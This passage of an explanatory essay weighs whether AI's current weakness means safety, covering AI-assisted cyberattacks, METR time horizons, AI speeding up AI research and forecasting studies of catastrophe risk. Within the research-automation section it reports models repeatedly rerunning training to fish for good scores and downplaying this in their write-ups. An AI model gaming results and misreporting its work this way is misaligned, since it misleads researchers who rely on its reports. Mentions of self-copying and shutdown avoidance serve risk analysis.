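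On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks. (The FBI's announcement calls them "SI-enabled", because a presidential order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. It has nothing to do with the superintelligence in the catastrophe scenarios.)

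The FBI described "largely automated cyberattacks" (quoted in Constantin, 2026), but people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026). The bureau did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were, so its warning shows that the attacks are real but not how much damage they do.

Its main example was ARTEX, an open-source testing tool that attackers began to abuse within weeks of its July release. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting the tool on 8 October. By 24 November, a count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet had reached 8,427, and about 90% of them had first appeared after that date in October. Some belonged to legitimate researchers, but the figures suggest that withdrawing a tool does little once people have copies.

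### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language behind some 70% of websites. Researchers noticed several bugs in it in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with some help from AI, turned two flaws more than ten years old into working attacks (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The team told the maintainers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October.

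The mass break-ins many people feared did not happen in the first days. On 22 October the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said this was because the flaws were more complicated to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

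The security company GreyNoise runs decoy computers to attract attackers. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts by 28 October, of which two succeeded, both from the same internet address. An attack can work only on a decoy that runs the vulnerable software, so these figures don't give a success rate for real websites.

Some real attacks succeeded. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected with the US government. Two days later, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Security specialists were still debating in December whether the response had been an overreaction, the question Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

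It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the defenders and how much to the difficulty of the attack. The episode fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defenders can use AI to find holes before attackers do. It also shows that AI can help people turn a bug that experts had dismissed into a threat to most of the web.

### How far is this from a catastrophe?

The reported harm from AI-assisted hacking in these cases is mainly break-ins, stolen data and services that went offline. To cause mass deaths, an attacker would have to do something much worse, such as cut off electricity, water or hospital care over a large area until backup supplies ran out. The attacker would have to get into many separate systems, some of them well defended, and keep the operators from restoring them by hand.

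AI systems have become somewhat more capable of helping people cause mass harm. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded three times on Cooling Tower, which shows that a model can sometimes attack industrial controls in a simulation. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. But after getting into a control system, an attacker would still have to do more to cause a long disaster.

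Financial damage could reach a comparable scale sooner. In 2017, without help from modern AI, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the US government's estimate. An AI-assisted attack of that size would far exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Given a widespread security weakness and an attacker willing to cause indiscriminate damage, existing methods would be enough.

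Defenders can limit the damage if they act quickly. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that developers of the widely used operating system Linux had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

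AISI's December results made NCSC's warnings more urgent. A week after its note about familiar weaknesses, NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This is compatible with the earlier note, which described what attackers were doing with cheap tools, because the new warning responded to what the best model could do with its safeguards off. How much of the gap between the two remains depends on whether the safeguards hold and how soon models without them become as capable.

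### Where the critics are right

The critics' claim is strongest for beginners trying to make a biological weapon. AI can give them expert answers, but in the only large trial it did not measurably help people finish the work, and the trial left out some of the hardest parts. For teams of trained biologists, the claim is mostly untested. It has weakened most for hacking, where models can now break into a moderately defended simulated network by themselves, though the attacks reported so far have fallen well short of a catastrophe.

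AI-assisted hacking is already common, so the damage from it may increase gradually and give people some warning. A biological attack could kill a great many people without any smaller deadly attacks before it, so a long run of failed attempts would be weaker evidence of safety than it would be for hacking.

A larger repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would do the most to settle the question about beginners. If it again found little or no uplift, the critics' case would be much stronger, because models have improved so much since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if it found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely. For hacking, the most useful test would be a range like Zero Energy with a competent security team defending it.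 The clearest real-world sign of greater danger would be an AI-run attack that stayed hidden for weeks inside a power or water company.

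## Does weakness today mean safety in the coming years?

Even if no current AI system could cause a catastrophe, that alone doesn't tell us how long people will stay safe. The weaknesses of today's systems show roughly how much AI would have to improve to become dangerous, but estimating how long that will take also requires knowing how fast AI is improving. The third premise of the critics' argument, that AI will continue to lack the necessary abilities for as long as matters, is therefore a claim about the rate of improvement, and few critics offer a figure for it.

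### Atomic power and fusion power

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Ng's comparison is persuasive partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. Russell thought a better comparison would be a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there. This is a good reason to think about safety before the technology arrives, but it doesn't show that the technology will arrive soon.

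On this question, people who worry about AI often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to say so, because physicists were splitting atoms by firing charged particles at them, nearly all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

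Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech in The Times the next day and soon thought of a different method. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory a year earlier, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard didn't know which element would do this and spent years testing the wrong ones. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, the first reactor ran in 1942, and an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima less than twelve years after the speech.

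Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but somebody found another. Similarly, a critic could be right that language models will never be capable of causing a catastrophe, and somebody could still develop a different kind of AI that is.

But people remember the speech because Rutherford was wrong, and many predicted technologies have never arrived. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and no power station runs on it yet. Aircraft became faster for about seventy years, until an American spy plane set a speed record in 1976 that no crewed jet has beaten. Airliners fly no faster now than they did in the 1960s. A critic can reasonably say that AI may stall too, and refuting that takes evidence about the present pace of progress and what sustains it, not the story about Rutherford. Aircraft speeds stalled largely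 because few customers would pay for faster planes, while investors are still paying for more capable AI.

### Extending the trend

The best-known measure of the pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Take a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks could measure reliably in May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed to reach it is

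log2(167/16) ≈ 3.4

This would take about 12 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 24 months at the older pace of one every seven months.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 16 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

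GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already about a working week. Reaching a working month would take about two more doublings, or 7 months at the fast pace and 14 at the slow one.

A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of its month-long tasks. 80% horizons have been about five times shorter than 50% horizons, so reaching 80% success on the same tasks would take another 2.3 doublings, or 8 more months at the fast pace and 16 at the slow one. On the made-up curve used earlier to explain METR's method, reaching 99% would take 7.7 doublings instead of 2.3, or between two and four and a half years. So even if the trend continues, an AI that can attempt a month's work may arrive years before one that people could safely leave to do it.

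The fast pace may also end. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes much of the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which at first took up a small part of the computing used in training. When it takes up 1%, a developer can do ten times as much and add only 9% to the total, but once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. The post therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, although METR changed its tasks in between.

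For the extrapolation to mean anything outside software, several more things have to be true:

- AI has to improve at other kinds of work at a similar pace. METR's tasks are mostly coding, which developers work especially hard to improve.
- Long projects have to be like short ones, only longer. Someone who spends a month on a project also has to notice when its goal was badly chosen and start again.
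- The AI has to be able to tell whether it is succeeding. A program can run its tests in seconds, but a manager may not know for a year whether a decision was right.
- The work must not consist mainly of waiting. Cells take days to grow however clever the person watching them is.

The evidence on the first condition is mixed but mostly points to fast improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. But benchmarks may exaggerate progress, so in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average. When an Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

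A one-month horizon is also not an established threshold for danger, because nobody has worked out how many hours of skilled work a catastrophe would take. Hacking takes far less than a month of such work.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anyone who projects a constant doubling time assumes that AI research will continue at its present speed. If AI helps with the research, the doublings could come faster and faster. METR looked for evidence of this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

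METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

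METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also reported that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

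Most of the evidence for the 80% figure is not public, because Anthropic redacted details including estimates of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark trend much better than the explanation for it.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from the same method later.

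METR's figures give this some support, since the speed-up falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone might show only a single jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, but that its unreleased models show the faster pace continuing. This rules out a single jump but not nostalgebraist's explanation, because a new training method could also raise the pace for years. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up a good deal, but it is uncertain how much of that is due to AI.

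### Cotra's tenfold estimate

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. In Anthropic's example, where computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, doubling the pace takes an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers must make three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
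2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress depends on the square root of the two multiplied together. With no extra computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour (√9 = 3), and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of it, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

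Cotra likens the tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. If today's speed-up helps build models that speed up research even more, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra doesn't treat that as certain.

She notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits her estimate. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

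OpenAI researchers' answers to a question from their company suggest a much lower figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If the remaining 60% with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). The question was hypothetical and concerned a different company, so it doesn't refute Cotra. But someone whose agents provided a tenfold speed-up should be willing to give up far more than 40% of the team.

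The amount of code engineers produce doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

### What happens when AI does the research

In direct tests, AI assists researchers well but does poorly when it has to do research independently. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the pilot compared two models, the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. The pilot also tested only one task, which had an easily measured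 goal.

AI agents have improved quickly at everyday research work from a low level, according to OpenAI's figures. EconoTimes reports that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents, so part of the rise may reflect better delegation.

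Agents do worst when they have to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once Epoch accounted for that. Sol also seemed to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

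Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 called this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" in its working notes and mentioned it only in passing in its write-up. People would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time it saves. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still didn't match it, so they had trouble with more than coming up with ideas.

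In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and processors for experiments. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem without help. They started with hypotheses much like those of the papers' authors, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. The original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

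This was a small study, and the authors knew that AI had written the papers they were grading. But before it began, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors. That did not happen, so people who follow this research closely had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

Agents don't seem to choose their own questions well either. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents wrote five papers on questions they had picked themselves, and AI reviewers rated the papers low for novelty.

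These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and can't help with the other 20%. A 100-day project then takes 28 days (8 + 20), which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI helps with at least 90% of the work, which is hard to believe if judgement and original ideas take up much of a researcher's time.

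Open-ended research may not account for much of AI progress, though. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving a score that a computer can measure. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents with poor judgement could speed it up enormously. Researchers can also change how they work, for example by running a hundred quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

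### The case for a plateau

Progress could still slow or stop, most obviously for lack of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that computing power may hold research back more as other obstacles disappear, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. *METR Time Horizons* expects that after 2030, increasing computing power at the present rate would cost trillions of dollars.

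Training data could also run short. In 2024, researchers at Epoch estimated that developers would be training models on nearly all publicly available human writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because it needs much less human writing, but it works best where a computer can check the answer. A shortage of text might therefore slow progress in judgement and writing more than in mathematics or hacking.

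Diminishing returns would matter even if AI did all the research. Suppose a first improvement to AI is worth one unit, and each improved AI then produces a further improvement 80% as large as the last. The gains (1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on) add up to 5, and progress stops there unless something else drives it. If each improvement were instead 20% larger than the last, the total would grow without limit. Whether recursive self-improvement runs away or fades out depends on whether the size of each improvement relative to the last is above or below 100%, and nobody has measured that ratio.

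Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research, but weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Some economists had expected extra research labour to make little difference without extra computing power. If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, they were wrong, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some useful algorithms may also work only in very large models, and finding them would take ever larger training runs. Davidson thinks an explosion may or may not happen, but expects automating AI research to make progress two or three times as fast even without one.

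Slow experiments are the best reason to expect AI's progress on physical tasks to plateau. An AI may suggest a thousand ways to improve a robot's grip or a laboratory procedure, but somebody has to try them, and each trial takes time. This delay matters a great deal for biological weapons and for any scenario in which AI has to run an economy without people, but much less for hacking, because an agent can test thousands of attacks on a copy of the software in a day.

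METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though Anthropic removed the details. Progress could plateau after that, but this would be reassuring only if it happened before AI became dangerous, and we can't predict from these arguments at what level progress would stop. AI that leveled off just above human ability at hacking, for example, would still be a serious danger.

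### How early do safeguards have to start?

How much warning people need depends on how long safeguards take to build. Companies can add some within days, as OpenAI did when it tightened the security around Astra in August. Laws take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. Nobody knows how long it will take to align systems far more capable than today's. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

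If dangerous systems are six years away and the safeguards take four years to build, people can wait two years before starting. If AI progress doubles in speed, the danger is three years away, and safeguards started today would be finished a year too late. AI might also speed up work on safeguards, and OpenAI hopes to use automated researchers for this. AI would help most with software and least with legislation, international agreements or new vaccine factories.

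Uncertainty about timing strengthens the case for starting work on safeguards early. Someone who thinks the danger is probably twenty years away might still see a 10% chance that it arrives within four. If the safeguards take four years to build, waiting means accepting that 10% chance of facing the danger without them.

Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. In 1976 the US government feared a deadly influenza pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people in a few months. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused about one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. Unnecessary restrictions on AI could delay useful medicines and protect large companies from competition, and people might ignore the next warning.

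Even so, a precaution can be worthwhile when the catastrophe it guards against probably won't happen. Suppose safeguards cost $10 billion and would halve the damage from a catastrophe that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. They would save $500 billion if the catastrophe happened, so they are worth buying if its probability is above 2% (0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion). At exactly 2%, the money would be wasted 98 times out of 100. Critics who oppose a safeguard because they think the scenarios are unlikely therefore need to estimate the probability and compare the expected savings with the safeguard's price.

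Some precautions against AI catastrophe require far greater sacrifices than others. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its use of processors for training and experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction therefore left little capacity idle, but restricting one model may also slow AI progress very little. Fixing vulnerable software and watching for new diseases would be useful even if AI never became dangerous. Stopping frontier development for several years would mean giving up far more if the alarm were false, so justifying it would require a much higher probability of catastrophe or a much worse catastrophe.

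## How do forecasters estimate the gap?

People who put a number on AI catastrophe usually break the question into two parts. They estimate the chance that AI will reach some capability threshold by a given date, then the chance of a catastrophe if it does, and multiply the two:

P(catastrophe) = P(threshold reached) × P(catastrophe if reached)

The critics' third premise, that AI will continue to lack the necessary abilities, concerns only the chance of reaching the threshold. Someone could expect extremely capable AI next year and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, perhaps because they trust developers to keep the AI under control.

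### How much of a disagreement is about capability?

Anna and Ben are two made-up forecasters. Anna puts the chance that AI reaches the threshold at 20% and the chance of a catastrophe after that at 5%, so her overall estimate is 1%. Ben puts them at 80% and 25%, so his is 20%. Their estimates differ twentyfold because they disagree by a factor of four about capability and a factor of five about danger. If Anna adopted only Ben's capability figure, her estimate would rise to 4%, and if she adopted only his danger figure, it would rise to 5%, both well short of his 20%.

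The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by AI that never reaches the threshold, such as a mediocre system in a nuclear command post. If Anna sees a 0.5% chance of such a catastrophe, she should add 0.4 percentage points (0.8 × 0.5%), which raises her estimate from 1% to 1.4%. The addition matters most to people who expect slow progress.

Some forecasters use more steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities, starting with whether anyone could build the necessary kind of AI:

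0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He later raised his estimate to above 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities have a large effect when they are multiplied together. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the result from 5% to 12%, and hardly anyone can tell whether a probability of this kind is 40% or 50%.

### What separates sceptics from people who are worried

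In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions). Participants forecast alone and in teams from June to October, and the institute rewarded them for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2% and 12%. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out. But the two groups had argued for months without reaching agreement, and the institute wanted to know why.

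Its next study, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", took place in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. They were forecasting the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

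The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the worried participants attributed their change to policymakers paying more attention to AI after GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

They hardly disagreed about whether AI would become powerful. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the chance of it by 2100 at 90%, and the median worried participant at 88%. If the catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing through gives a rough idea of how dangerous each group thought it would be:

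- Sceptics: 0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%
- Worried participants: 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%

So nearly all of the gap came from disagreement about how dangerous AI would be. The sceptics did not think that AI would stay weak. This is awkward for critics who rely on the inability argument, since these careful sceptics reached a very low estimate without it.

But the threshold may have been too low to show how much the groups disagreed about capability. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If displacement were the threshold, much more of the gap would come from disagreement about whether AI will reach it by 2100. Some sceptics thought that severe harm would also take strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The groups also disagreed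 about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

Near-term capability explained very little of the gap. One of the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They illustrate the effect of even a fairly useful crux with a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks the crux has a 20% chance of coming true. The sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4% if it did and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

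The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The attack on Hugging Face comes close to what they had in mind, although the agents did not copy themselves. People who worry about AI mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, so evidence that would persuade one group would often not persuade the other.

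The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent experts in general. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, also helped find the worried group. But Koçak and colleagues, who used a completely different method, note that both studies found that the disagreement came more from differences over causes and forecasts than from moral values.

The groups' estimates were also much closer when forecasters considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many sceptics did not find their own numbers comforting. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

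### When will the capability arrive?

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the largest surveys of AI researchers' forecasts, polling people who had published at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date in the 2022 survey was 2060.

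The same 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the median answer for tasks, although occupations are made up of tasks and the two questions are nearly the same. At least one of those dates can't reflect a settled opinion. The survey is also three years old, and its median estimate of a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction dates from before AI agents could do much.

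The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more up to date because it repeats its surveys about once a month. It began in 2025 with about 340 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, so the median is an incomplete summary of their views.

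Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, and costs no more than five times as much. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Multiplying the figures gives a rough unconditional forecast:

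- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

Superforecasters, who had been more skeptical than the experts in 2022, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047. They also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

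Having a panel vote on whether something has happened avoids arguments over definitions, but the results are easy to misread. In its first wave, LEAP asked what share of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after criticism. The two are different because an expert could answer 23% while being certain that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will and otherwise nobody will.

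The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who published *AI 2027*, expect dangerous abilities much sooner. They estimate when AI will pass certain milestones and revise the dates every few months. One milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

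The change was partly due to METR's horizons growing faster than he had assumed. But he had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. This second change by itself removes about 1.6 doublings (log2 of 3), or a little over six months at his assumed pace of four months per doubling.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. For example, if AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast today and the remainder of 0.5 doubled every six months, programmers would be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two years.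 Forecasters using this method must still decide what speed-up amounts to an automated coder.

METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled then changed their forecasts again. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They found METR's result very surprising because it put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

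A shift of more than a year in three months is a large change to base on one estimate. METR's own estimate was very uncertain, and METR only guessed at AI's share of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion.

Others moved in the same direction that month. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outdoes most professionals at nearly everything, so the two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest.

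Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years off, and that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of how fast AI had advanced in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and what this suggested about AI research.

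Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the quickest of these dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo on 27 November. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep finding big improvements with a fixed supply of computing power and data, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They also disagreed about how AI systems would treat people once the systems far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that present systems mostly seem nice. So their argument, like Anna and Ben's, has two parts. But both thought even Erdil's odds were high enough to call for a serious plan.

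### How likely is a catastrophe if it does?

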